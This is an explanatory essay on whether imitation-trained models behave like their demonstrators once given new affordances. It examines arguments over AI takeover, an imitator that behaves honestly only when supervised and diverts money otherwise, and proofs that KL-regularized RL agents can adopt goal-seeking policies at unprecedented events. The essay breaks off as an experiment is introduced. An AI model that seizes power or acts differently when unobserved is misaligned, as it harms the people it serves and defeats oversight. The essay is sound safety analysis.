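# Whether an imitation model's action frequencies predict its behavior under new affordances

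## What does it mean to predict a model from the actions in its training data?

An imitation model, or imitator, is a machine-learning model trained to predict or reproduce the actions of others, called its demonstrators. Demonstrators may be people or programs, and their recorded actions may be turns of a steering wheel, mouse clicks or written words. The large language models behind today's AI assistants are first trained to imitate written text, and much of their later training is also imitation.

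An imitation model learns from records of what its demonstrators did, so the obvious way to forecast its behavior is to count how often they took each action. If the drivers in the records stop at 97% of red lights, the model will probably stop at about 97% of them too. Such forecasts are harder to trust once the model receives something its demonstrators lacked, such as a software tool, a password or authority to spend money. Some people argue, for instance, that a faithful imitator of humans would not seize power, because no human ever has. The quality of a forecast like that depends on which actions were counted and how many opportunities the demonstrators had to take them.

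### Behavior cloning

The simplest way to build an imitator is behavior cloning, which uses ordinary supervised learning to train a model to predict the recorded action from the recorded situation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) divides the procedure into four steps. The developer collects demonstrations, chooses a type of model, chooses a loss (a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the recorded actions) and then adjusts the model's parameters to make the loss small. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in any situation.

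The choice of loss determines whether the policy keeps the demonstrators' action frequencies. Pearce and Zhu (2021), in *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, trained an agent to play a first-person shooter from about 95 hours (5.5 million frames) of other people's games. At first they used squared error for the mouse movements. Given two pathways, the agent headed for a point midway between them, because the average of left and right has the smallest squared error even if no player ever went there. They had more success when the agent assigned a probability to each of a fixed set of mouse movements, 19 horizontal and 13 vertical.

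For a policy that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded action. *LM-GRASP* (2026), in which a language model learns to order jobs by copying a search procedure, uses this loss. Averaged over $m$ records, it is:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the situation in record number $i$, $a_i$ is the action the demonstrator took in it, and $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gave to that action. The loss on a record is 0.02 if this probability is 98%, and 3.9 if it is 2%. The average loss is smallest when each action's probability equals its share of the records for that situation. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) writes this share as the number of records in which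 the demonstrator took action $a$ in situation $s$, divided by the number of records of situation $s$.

### Language models as imitators

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to assign a probability to each possible next token. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a special case of behavior cloning, in which the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the demonstrator is whoever wrote the text. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole passage, so minimizing the log loss over tokens amounts to finding the model that makes the recorded passages most probable.

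Forecasting by counting is supported by a 2024 theorem from Foster and colleagues, which Rohatgi and colleagues restate. The theorem assumes that the set of candidate models contains the demonstrators' true policy. It compares the distribution of passages the trained model produces with the distribution the demonstrators produce. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the squared Hellinger distance between the two (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) is at most $2\log(N/\delta)/n$, where $N$ is the number of candidate models and $n$ is the number of recorded passages. The distance goes to zero as $n$ grows. The model's rate for any kind of passage, including passages in which someone does something alarming, can exceed the demonstrators' rate by no more than the Hellinger distance.

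A new tool puts both of the theorem's conditions in doubt. The first is that the candidate set contains the true policy. Rohatgi and colleagues show that when it doesn't, the error of next-token prediction can grow with the length of the passage. The second is that contexts come from the same source as the training contexts, so the guarantee does not cover a context that begins with instructions for a tool that no demonstrator had.

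People write about what other people do, so a model trained on text learns about actions other than writing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model, one trained only to predict text, to an author who has to understand the characters in a story. In the paper's example, a base model continues a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a job reference while David secretly wants the same job. The model has David write a lukewarm reference. Predicting the next words correctly required some grasp of what a person in David's position would do. Counting actions in text is complicated, however, because writers dwell on betrayals more than on uneventful days, so the share of characters in David's position who undercut a friend need not match the share of real people who do.

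### From base model to agent

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and intermediate versions for every training stage of one model family, which makes the family a convenient example. They first trained the base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more chosen to improve skills such as mathematics and coding, then on 50 or 100 billion for handling long documents. They then used supervised finetuning on example responses, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning (RL), which makes actions more likely when they earn reward. For the larger "thinking" model, the base stages took about 47 days and the later stages about 9.

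Supervised finetuning is still behavior cloning. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes it as keeping the same likelihood loss but using a much smaller, curated set of demonstrations. Prompting alone can also produce a rudimentary assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, Askell and colleagues did this in 2021 by giving a base model fourteen sample conversations and letting it continue the pattern. RL instead raises the expected reward of the model's own outputs, with no recorded action to match, so it shifts the learned frequencies toward whatever scored well.

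A model becomes an agent when software acts on what it writes. A tool call is structured output, such as a search query or a command, that a program executes before adding the result to the model's context. The model processes both the call and the result as text. *OpenSearch-VL* (2026) is a recipe for training search agents, and its tool training starts with plain imitation of 36,592 expert trajectories, followed by an RL stage. The imitation loss covers the expert's reasoning and tool calls but not the search results, which serve only as context. We can therefore count how often an expert in a given position called each tool in those trajectories, but we have no such frequencies for a tool added later.

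### Affordances

The agent has just gained an affordance, a word that the psychologist James Gibson coined for what surroundings offer an animal and that AI auditors have adopted. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, written by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at the testing organization Apollo Research, defines a system's available affordances as its "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world", such as internet access. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) keeps that definition in its framework for policymakers and defines permissions separately, as authorizations to use affordances. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes much the same distinction between "access" and "permissions".

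For forecasting, the broader sense of "affordance", which covers both ability and permission, is more useful, though the two appear differently in the records. An employee without a file's password cannot open it, but one who has the password and only lacks permission can, so records of the second kind of employee are evidence about what people do when they are able to act.

Sharkey and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do. If a model has no internet connection but could browse the web with one, browsing is an "absolute capability" of the model but not a "contextual capability". Connecting it expands its contextual capabilities without changing its absolute ones. A propensity is the tendency to show one behavior over another. For example, GPT-3.5 could write harmful content, as users who tricked it showed, but it usually refused. Giving a trained model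 a new affordance doesn't change its parameters, but nobody has yet seen what those parameters produce in the new situation, and the training data may contain nothing similar.

### Three ways to count

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000,000 recorded episodes of office work. The person has access to a private file in 1% of them (10,000 episodes) and reads it in 2% of those (200 episodes). Reading then has a marginal frequency of 0.02% across all episodes and a conditional frequency of 2% across the episodes in which it was possible.

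Suppose also that the company had vetted everyone with access for discretion, and that other employees would read the file 6% of the time if they could. The counterfactual rate, which is the rate if everyone had access, would then be 1% of 2% plus 99% of 6%, or 5.96%. This is almost 300 times the marginal frequency.

The marginal frequency depends on both opportunity and inclination, and the two can't be separated without more information. The same 200 readings would have occurred if all employees had access and one in 5,000 used it, or if only 200 had access and all of them used it. The conditional frequency accounts for opportunity, but it describes only the people who had access, who may differ from everyone else.

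*Missing data as data* (Basiri and Brunsdon, 2022) describes a similar case from insurance. A database of burglary claims contains no burglaries of uninsured homes. Households without insurance tend to have low incomes, and many can't afford an alarm either. An analyst who treated the records as complete would find a "phantom" group of unprotected homes that are never burgled, and would underestimate the value of alarms. Vetting in the office example filters the data the way insurance does here. If people had instead sought access because they wanted to snoop, the bias would run the other way, and the conditional frequency would be higher than the counterfactual rate.

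When everyone gets access, an ideal imitator by default reproduces the conditional frequency, 2%. Among the 10,000 episodes with visible access, a model that gives reading a probability of 2% has an average loss of 0.098. At 6% the loss would be 0.117, and at 0.02% it would be 0.171. Training therefore pushes toward 2%. One sensible interpretation is that, because access goes together with having passed the vetting in the records, a context that shows access is evidence that the person is discreet, and the imitator acts as a discreet person would.

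That answer holds only if the context shows the access and nothing else of relevance. An imitator conditions on what is in front of it:

| What the context reveals | Matching episodes | Readings among them | Ideal imitator's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about access | 1,000,000 | 200 | 0.02% |
| A logo seen by everyone with access and a tenth of the rest | 109,000 | 200 | 0.18% |
| Access | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
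| Access, and no vetting | 0 | 0 | Not fixed by the records |

The last row is closest to a real new affordance. The training loss is an average over records, and no record shows an unvetted person with access, so the loss is the same whatever probability the model assigns there. The fraction that Gavenski and colleagues use becomes zero divided by zero. Their definition assigns a probability of zero to any pair of situation and action missing from the records, which is fine for summarizing the records but would be a bad forecast of human behavior. A neural network generalizes from its training data instead. It might assign a probability near 6% if it had learned from other text how people treat secrets they come across, or stay near 2% if it ignored the remark about vetting.

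### Sampling and temperature

A model that has learned exactly the right probabilities may still not act at those rates, because a separate step turns probabilities into actions. Most systems have a setting for this step called temperature, $t$. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the usual rule, which raises each probability to the power $1/t$ and then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

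$$q_t(a) = \frac{q(a)^{1/t}}{\sum_b q(b)^{1/t}}$$

At temperature $t=1$, the model samples from the distribution it learned. If it has a 2% chance of reading the file and a 98% chance of leaving it alone, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the chance of reading to 0.04%, and a temperature of 2 raises it to 12.5%. As $t$ approaches zero, the model always takes the most likely action and never reads the file. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) also describes two other common settings, which remove the least likely tokens before sampling. Top-k keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. If that total is 95%, top-p removes the 2% option of reading the file.

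Pearce and Zhu's game-playing agent seldom assigned reloading, jumping or firing a probability above one half at any given moment, so if it had always taken the most likely option, it would hardly ever have fired its gun. They instead sampled those actions at their learned probabilities. For steering, they used the most likely option because sampling made the movement jerky. The agent therefore reproduced its demonstrators' frequencies for some actions, but not for steering.

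When actions take several tokens, lowering the temperature token by token is not the same as sharpening the distribution over whole sequences, as *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves. Suppose a model opens the file 40% of the time, always with the same command, and otherwise writes one of six polite replies, each 10% of the time. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to each token lowers the rate of opening the file to 31%, if the first token determines only whether the model opens the file or replies. Squaring the probabilities of whole sequences instead raises the rate to 73%, because the command is more likely than any single reply. Comparing a model's rate with a human rate therefore requires knowing which procedure produced the model's rate.

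Setting the temperature to 1 samples from the model's current distribution, which may differ after post-training from the one it learned from people. *Sample What You Say* (2026) reports in its literature review that instruction-tuned models asked for a random draw collapse to a single answer, even though they can describe the requested distribution correctly, and that this collapse grows with each stage of post-training. Outside testers also can't always choose the temperature. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, notes that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores temperature, top-p and top-k settings.

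### No occurrences and no opportunities

If nobody in the office example had read the file, the count of zero could be strong evidence that the rate of reading it is low. If the true rate per opportunity is $p$, the chance of seeing no occurrence in $n$ independent opportunities is $(1-p)^n$. That chance drops to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. Statisticians therefore use the rule of three, which says that after $n$ opportunities without an occurrence, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly $3/n$. Drug-safety specialists apply it to side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that it also works for subgroups, such as an age band.

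With 10,000 people who could have read the file and didn't, the bound is 0.03%. Using all 1,000,000 episodes would give 0.0003%, which is a hundred times too low, because in 990,000 of them the person couldn't have read the file. If nobody had access, $n$ is zero and the chance of seeing no occurrence is 100% whatever the rate, so the record puts no limit on how often people would look if they could.

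The bound also applies only to the population sampled. A sample of 10,000 vetted employees bounds the rate for vetted employees, but not for unvetted ones, for whom $n$ is zero. Basiri and Brunsdon add that $n$ has to be the effective sample size, which can be far smaller than the number of rows when the data weren't collected at random. If the 10,000 episodes came from 50 people with steady habits, the effective sample size would be closer to 50 than to 10,000, and the bound would be around 6%.

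A low bound can still allow problems at scale, since a rate of 0.03% permits up to 300 readings in a million uses of the model. An action that never appears in the records can also have a nonzero probability under an imitation model, because language models ordinarily give every token some probability. How small that probability is depends on how the model generalizes. To evaluate the argument that no human has ever seized power, we therefore need to know $n$, the number of people who were ever in a position to try.

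## Does the lack of takeovers in human history show that a human imitator would not attempt one?

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, AI Magazine, November 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument that a human imitator would not seize power. Cohen and Hutter argue that a very advanced supervised learning algorithm trained to imitate humans is very unlikely to take over the world, leaving people unable to defend themselves, and then wipe them out or let them die out.

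Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and accepted extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human and easy to tell apart from one. Because training pushes the model toward being indistinguishable from humans, they think anyone who predicts catastrophe from imitation should have to defend every step of the scenario.

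The first premise states a marginal frequency, since it counts everyone who ever lived, regardless of what they were able to do. The second is a claim about a counterfactual rate.

| Action | Marginal frequency | Conditional frequency | Counterfactual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining total control over humanity | 0 in about 100 billion people | 0 out of 0 | Unknown |
| Accepting extinction after gaining control | 0 in about 100 billion people | 0 out of 0 | Probably low, on indirect evidence |

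Probably none of the 100 billion people in history could have taken over the world. If all of them had been able to, the rule of three would put the rate of takeovers below 3 in 100 billion, but with no opportunities the rule gives no bound.

Another problem with the first premise is that it counts successful takeovers, while predicting behavior requires counting attempts. Many rulers have tried to conquer everything within reach, and none conquered the whole world. If a thousand people had tried for total control with no chance of getting it, history would still contain no successes, just as if nobody had tried.

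Training can penalize an imitator for differing from humans only in situations that appear in the records, so it helps little that a takeover would be easy to recognize as unlike human behavior. In the office example, the records left out unvetted employees with access. Two imitators could match every recorded human action and still differ in what they would do if they had the means to take over.

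The second premise has better support. Nobody has faced the choice, but people's ordinary behavior and writing give a great deal of evidence that they want themselves and their families to live. The premise concerns only extinction, though, so it does not rule out an imitator that takes control and keeps everyone alive under its rule. And if the first premise fails, the argument depends entirely on the second. If 10% of people able to take control would do so, and 1% of those would accept extinction, the rate is 0.1% per opportunity, and the chance of at least one extinction over 1,000 independent opportunities is 63%. The 1% has to be an estimate for people who would seize power, who may care less about others than the average person does.

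### Incapacity or restraint

Vasco Grilo (2024) linked to a preprint of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Matthew Barnett raised the main objection. Barnett agreed that imitation is probably safe but found the argument weak. Humans have never had total control because none has been able to get it, so "we have zero data on what a human would do" with that ability. Barnett was optimistic because of doubts that imitation would make AIs that powerful. That is a much less comforting reason, as Barnett acknowledged, because almost any AI design is safe if it is weak enough.

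Grilo replied that few people want that kind of power. A random person given $10 million would have little reason to risk it for $10 trillion, which might help someone gain control over humanity, and would do better to put it in investment funds. A good imitator would share this attitude and stop accumulating power long before it had a chance to dominate anyone.

This improves on the original premise because many people have had $10 million and the option of gambling it for more, so there is a conditional frequency to look up. But that frequency measures how people weigh a small chance of vast wealth against a large chance of ruin. If a new affordance made the wealth easy to take without risking ruin, diminishing returns would be only a weak reason to decline.

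Barnett accepted that a good imitator would probably avoid very large risks, but still thought there had been no takeovers because no strategy for one was feasible. Barnett added that agents indifferent to risk tend to go bankrupt eventually, whether or not they imitate humans, so imitation explains little of the tendency to avoid such risks.

The two then disagreed about how many people would want $10 trillion without the broad consent of others. Grilo thought very few would, while Barnett thought many would, provided they could really spend it. Barnett would be surprised if the share were below 10% and very surprised if it were below 1%. These estimates are guesses, since experimenters can give people new options and watch what they choose, but can't offer anyone a tenth of the world's resources.

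Grilo also argued that humans usually acquire power gradually, so a good imitator would avoid acquiring it suddenly. Barnett answered that the pace reflects people's abilities and is little evidence of their desires. I think Barnett is right. Like the lack of takeovers, slow gains by people who could gain power only slowly don't show what those people would do if they could gain it faster. People who suddenly gained wealth or high office would be better evidence, because they could choose how fast to use it.

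Grilo also expected that there would be many imitators and that none would become nearly omnipotent overnight, so each would face opposition from the others and from humans. Barnett agreed, but took this as support for the incapacity view, because such opposition makes imitators safe by denying them the opportunity to take over. Opposition among imitators is also a less dependable check than opposition among people, who have different interests, because many of the imitators might be copies of one model and might respond to the same opportunity in the same way.

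Geoffrey Miller, another commenter on Grilo's post, asked whom the model would be imitating. Some people do want human extinction, or at least mass death, and Miller named radical environmental activists and jihadist terrorists as examples. Grilo answered that such groups would not be the ones training the most powerful models, given that Google's Gemini had cost $630 million, and that calling for extinction is very different from being willing to cause it. But a model trained on everyone's text has already learned from extremists' text, without anyone training a separate model on it. When the context reads like an extremist's writing, extremists' action frequencies are the relevant ones for predicting what the model will do.

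### Planning better than a person would

The objections so far assume that the imitator is accurate. Cohen and Hutter set out to rebut six arguments, several of which concern a hidden subroutine with its own goals. Another, from David Krueger's 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, concerns ordinary generalization from recorded actions. Krueger argued that human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model biased toward simple explanations should learn something close to a planning process, but probably not exactly the right one. A person might plan only a few years ahead, or want only so much of something, and the model might learn to plan without those limits. Krueger was unsure how serious this was and said the errors might be fairly harmless.

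Cohen and Hutter restate the worry as the possibility that an imitator may learn "accomplish X optimally" because it is often a simpler concept than "accomplish X as a human would". They reply that a predictor has to fit all of its data, and a model that acted like a human in most contexts and optimally in a few special ones would be a cumbersome explanation of the whole dataset. They also point out that no human has ever acted optimally in the sense of taking over the world just to be sure of reaching a goal. Even someone who agonizes for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from a planner that would do so. An advanced learning algorithm will probably find any small change to the model that makes it fit the data better.

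Most of this reply holds up, but the missing takeovers contribute little to it. Where a takeover is impossible, a perfect planner would not attempt one either, so the lack of attempts fits both explanations equally well. The useful evidence is that people constantly pass up everyday advantages they could have had, because they are tired, satisfied or decent. Suppose that people pass up a certain kind of advantage 80% of the time and an optimal planner would pass it up 10% of the time. Each passed-up chance then favors the human explanation by a factor of eight, and ten in a row favor it by a factor of about a billion. Ordinary records contain huge numbers of such chances.

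The lack of takeovers in human history rules out a planner that is optimal everywhere, but it doesn't settle why people hold back. If they hold back out of decency, an accurate imitator should do the same with new tools. But if they hold back because they expect to be caught, it should hold back less when a new tool makes getting caught unlikely. The imitator would then still be matching human behavior, because it would be correctly predicting that people with that tool would attempt takeovers more often than anyone has observed.

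### Continuing a story about a superintelligence

Takeovers are missing from history, but language models also learn from fiction, where takeovers are common. Cohen and Hutter find an argument like this in a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen, in which a model trained on human text comes to treat its own recent outputs as the origin story of a superintelligent AI. The model continues the story as it expects such stories to go, with the AI taking over the world.

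They reply first that the model would have no reason to believe this by default, since humans on Earth did write its training data. Someone could arrange it deliberately, as with ChaosGPT, an agent that a user instructed to destroy humanity. Even then, they argue, the model would be imitating a human author, and human authors don't know how to take over the world. Writing that a character seized every data center doesn't make it happen, so the character would not take over the real world "even if the character's actions were connected to an internet terminal" while the author was writing.

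This argument works well against a vague story, because no software can execute "it seized every data center". An agent, however, has to write a command, a search or an email in a format that a program will accept. The relevant human text is then closer to the working code and persuasive messages that people have also written than to a novel. An imitator can combine those with a motive taken from fiction, even if no single author ever had both.

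Tools also return results, which a novelist never gets. An agent can use those results to repair a plan that would fail as written. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and each attempt at a step works 70% of the time. With one attempt per step, the whole plan would work 0.08% of the time. If the agent can see each failure and make up to three independent attempts at every step, the figure rises to 58%.

The calculation assumes that the model can perform every step and that failures go unpunished. A plan to take over the world would probably include steps that no human knows how to carry out, and retrying does not help with those. Cohen and Hutter's reply therefore still gives reason to doubt that a model with human-level knowledge would succeed in a takeover. It gives much less reason to doubt that such a model would attempt one, or that it would cause smaller harms through steps people already know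 how to perform.

### Does predicting people take only human ability?

The reply about human authors also depends on the model knowing no more than they do. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that training on human text doesn't impose this limit. The internet probably contains a list of large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Writing the list is easy because the writer can start with the primes, but predicting the factors requires factoring each number. Similarly, scientists can copy their results from an experiment, but a model predicting the text of their paper has to work out the results in advance. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who can predict and perform someone's mistakes without being prone to them herself.

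This claim is about the model's ability and doesn't imply different action frequencies. A superhuman predictor continuing a human author's work would still write a plan with human flaws, because the author would have written one. The extra ability matters when something in the context calls for it. Replying to Yudkowsky's post, Tom Shlomi gave the example of a model trained on chess games in which the winner's name comes before the moves. Shlomi argued that a good enough predictor would play superhuman chess if the context began by announcing that its side wins. Another commenter, titotal, countered that a model trained only on human games would learn human chess and would lose badly to the chess engine Stockfish.

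Probability theory supports a bit of each view. For any sequence of actions and any announced outcome:

$$P(\text{actions} \mid \text{outcome}) = P(\text{actions}) \times \frac{P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{actions})}{P(\text{outcome})} \le \frac{P(\text{actions})}{P(\text{outcome})}$$

If White wins half of all games, telling an accurate predictor in advance that White wins can at most double the probability it assigns to any complete game, so it would still mostly play like a human against human-like replies. If the stated outcome has a probability of one in a million, the probability of a game can increase up to a million-fold. Human frequencies therefore constrain the model least when the context describes an unprecedented outcome, such as an agent's successful takeover. However, such a description is most likely made up, in which case a good predictor would continue it as fiction.

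Paul Christiano, who worked on the early methods for training language models from human feedback, agreed with Yudkowsky that such models are predictors and could in the limit become much smarter than people. He asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting what a human would say. One test is to ask the model directly for the outcome of a news story, then ask it to predict a person reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the second answer is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. Jan Kulveit added that models have limited resources, so a perfect predictor's behavior is a poor guide to what a real one learns. The most efficient way to predict a person's systematic errors is often to reproduce the process that causes them.

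A model that learns to plan by copying the steps people take learns from examples that also show people's scruples. This makes human behavior a better guide to what the model would do with a new tool. A model that learned to predict people's actions without copying those steps could match them just as closely in familiar situations, but there would be less reason to expect the match to continue elsewhere.

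### How far imitation reaches beyond human data

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who expects advanced AI to be ruthless by default, makes an exception for imitators. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) (2026), Byrnes argues that an AI has only two practical ways to accomplish impressive things. It can imitate skilled humans, in which case it isn't ruthless by default, because the humans aren't. Or it can be a consequentialist, which has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfill them. Byrnes thinks only consequentialism can go far beyond human knowledge. On this view, either language models will keep relying on imitation and never become superintelligent, or someone will change them in a way that makes them both superintelligent and ruthless.

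A commenter on the post objected that humans invented writing, so a perfect imitator of humans should be able to invent things too. Byrnes responded with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed box. Byrnes argued that they could produce anything like human scientific progress only if a consequentialist process decided which new ideas to keep, and that this process would gradually dilute what the models had learned from people. The commenter replied that this is a defect in current models, which fail to imitate human learning, and not a limit on imitation itself. Byrnes answered that language models can imitate a person today, or the same person after a month of studying category theory (a branch of mathematics), but can't imitate how the person changes over that month in a way that carries over to subjects absent from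 their training data.

The commenter also pointed out that RL makes up a growing share of language-model training. Byrnes's exemption for language models rests on his view, stated in February 2026, that their abilities come almost entirely from imitating text, so it weakens as RL's share grows. Cohen and Hutter's safety argument for imitators also excludes RL agents that plan over the long term, which they consider dangerous. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe all current cutting-edge language models as RL agents, trained with a penalty on their KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another) from a model that only predicts. The safety argument for imitators applies to that predictive model, so the finished agent needs a separate safety argument.

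Even a pure imitator can have more power than its own inventiveness would give it, because affordances can also come from outside the model. Barnett doubts that imitation would give AIs godlike powers, and Byrnes doubts that it can take them far beyond human knowledge, but a developer could still give an imitator the credentials for a national power grid, or let it run a hundred thousand copies of itself with access to bank accounts. Either would create an opportunity that none of its demonstrators had, without making the model any cleverer.

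## What can an imitator infer about a situation its demonstrators never faced?

If an agent holds credentials that no demonstrator had, it has no recorded action to copy, so its behavior depends on how it extrapolates from the records it has. Theorists study this with an idealized learner, the Bayesian imitator, because they can calculate exactly how it extrapolates.

### Bayesian imitation

A Bayesian imitator starts with a set of hypotheses about its demonstrator. Each hypothesis is a complete policy, which covers even histories that have never occurred. Each also has a starting weight. For every recorded action, the imitator multiplies a hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that action, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to one. To predict the next action $a$ after a history $h$, it averages the hypotheses' predictions by weight. In *RL, but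 don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues write this as:

$$\xi(a \mid h) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\,\nu(a \mid h), \qquad w(\nu \mid h) \propto w(\nu)\,\nu(h)$$

Here $\xi$ is the imitator, $w(\nu)$ is the starting weight of hypothesis $\nu$, and $\nu(h)$ is the probability of the recorded history $h$ under $\nu$.

Suppose the demonstrator is a clerk who pays suppliers, and a manager countersigned every payment in the records. A new tool will let the imitator pay without a countersignature. The imitator has three hypotheses about the clerk:

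| Hypothesis | Correct payments when countersigned | Diverts money when unsupervised | Starting weight | Weight after 100 records with one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 99% | Never | 60% | 85.7% |
| Honest when checked | 99% | Always | 10% | 14.3% |
| Careless | 90% | Never | 30% | 0.03% |

The records nearly eliminate the careless hypothesis, which predicted about ten mistakes. Part of its weight went to "honest when checked", which rose from 10% to 14.3%. The two remaining hypotheses gave the same probability to every recorded action, so the ratio of their weights is still six to one, and would be even after a million records. They make opposite predictions about the first unsupervised payment. The imitator averages these predictions, so it diverts the money with a probability of 14.3% even if the real clerk is perfectly honest.

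A single record of the clerk paying a supplier honestly without a countersignature would cut that weight to zero. Countersigned payments can't do this, however many there are, because the ratio between two hypotheses' weights changes only when the hypotheses assign different probabilities to the records.

The six-to-one ratio is therefore an assumption the imitator started with, not a result of counting the clerk's actions. A better set of hypotheses would cover people in general, so that records of other workers with unsupervised access to money could change the ratio. Language models learn from much text about embezzlers and honest treasurers, so their extrapolation should be better than a guess. The less the new tool resembles anything people have written about, the less that text helps.

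The Bayesian imitator is a common idealization of language models, which don't actually store a list of weighted hypotheses. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) models in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, as this kind of averaging over possible tasks.

### KL divergence

How far the clerk's imitator is from the clerk depends on the direction of measurement. The KL divergence of a policy $\pi$ from a policy $\beta$ is:

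$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_x \pi(x) \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\beta(x)}$$

The sum is over everything the policies might do. The result is in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If $\pi$ is acting, the KL divergence is the average evidence an observer gets for $\pi$ over $\beta$.

On the first unsupervised payment, an honest clerk has a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the imitator, because the imitator behaves honestly six times out of seven. An agent that always diverts the money has a KL divergence of 1.95 nats (ln 7) from the imitator and an infinite divergence from the honest clerk, who never diverts it.

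Training by prediction makes the demonstrator's divergence from the imitator small, and the KL penalty in later RL training keeps the agent's divergence from the imitator small. Cohen and colleagues prove that these two conditions together do not limit the agent's divergence from the demonstrator. In the example, an agent allowed two nats of divergence from the imitator could divert every payment it handled. Only the first diversion adds to that divergence, because the imitator then puts all its weight on "honest when checked" and predicts further diversions.

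### The theorem on novel situations

In the clerk example, someone had to think of the hypothesis "honest when checked" and give it a tenth of the weight. Cohen and colleagues show that if an imitator's set of hypotheses is broad enough, it always includes others like this one. They use Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction whose hypotheses are all the policies a computer program could produce. A program $n$ bits long has a starting weight of $2^{-n}$, so shorter programs count for more. $K(x)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes or recognizes $x$.

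The theorem concerns an event $E$ that happens for the first time. One of the paper's examples of an event is that the agent's next action will probably send an email to the White House. Let $U$ be any goal, expressed as a score for each possible history, and let $v$ be any expected score below the best achievable one. Then there is a policy $\pi$ that scores more than $v$ in expectation and satisfies:

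$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) < K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d \ \text{ bits}$$

The divergence covers all the agent's actions from the event until the end of the period that $U$ scores, whatever the environment does in response. The third term is the length of a program that outputs the target score multiplied by the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant $d$ doesn't depend on the event, the goal or the time. Cohen and colleagues describe it as the small amount of code needed for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements.

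Writing $\Delta$ for the right-hand side, the proof goes as follows:

1. Take the program for any hypothesis about the demonstrator. Build a second program that runs the first one until $E$ happens, and from then on searches for a policy that scores above $v$ and follows it.
2. The second program is at most $\Delta$ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's.
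3. Until $E$ happens, both programs make identical predictions. The records therefore leave the ratio of their weights unchanged.
4. Every hypothesis has a partner of this kind, so the partners together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight when $E$ occurs.
5. After $E$, all the partners predict the same high-scoring policy. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that this policy gives it, which limits the KL divergence to $\Delta$ bits.

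The argument does not depend on how the demonstrators behaved or how many records there are. More data can only use up the simple events, leaving ones that take longer to describe. This happens extremely slowly, because the arrival of any given moment is unprecedented and some far-off moments, such as step number $10^{100}$, have very short descriptions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. A new affordance is a natural candidate for $E$, because "the first time a payment tool is available" is a short description.

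The theorem is much more worrying for an agent that seeks high scores than for a plain imitator. A program of only 100 characters takes 800 bits at eight bits per character. If $\Delta$ were 800, the guaranteed share of the weight would be less than one part in $10^{240}$, and there would be no practical reason to expect the high-scoring policy when sampling from the imitator. An RL agent searches for such policies and can adopt one if its total permitted divergence is large enough. If training permitted 0.05 nats of divergence per token, the total would reach 800 bits after about 11,000 tokens, which is a modest amount of text for an agent.

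Limiting a different measure of distance would not solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues also consider total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. An agent with a limit on that distance would raise the probability only of actions that are optimal for its goal, even if the imitator copied the demonstrator perfectly. A KL limit at least rules out any action to which the imitator gives zero probability, but a Bayesian imitator with a broad prior rarely gives an action zero probability.

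### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on the base model of Mixtral-8x7B, an older language model. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, an RL agent wrote the teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small sentiment model scored how positive the reply was from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

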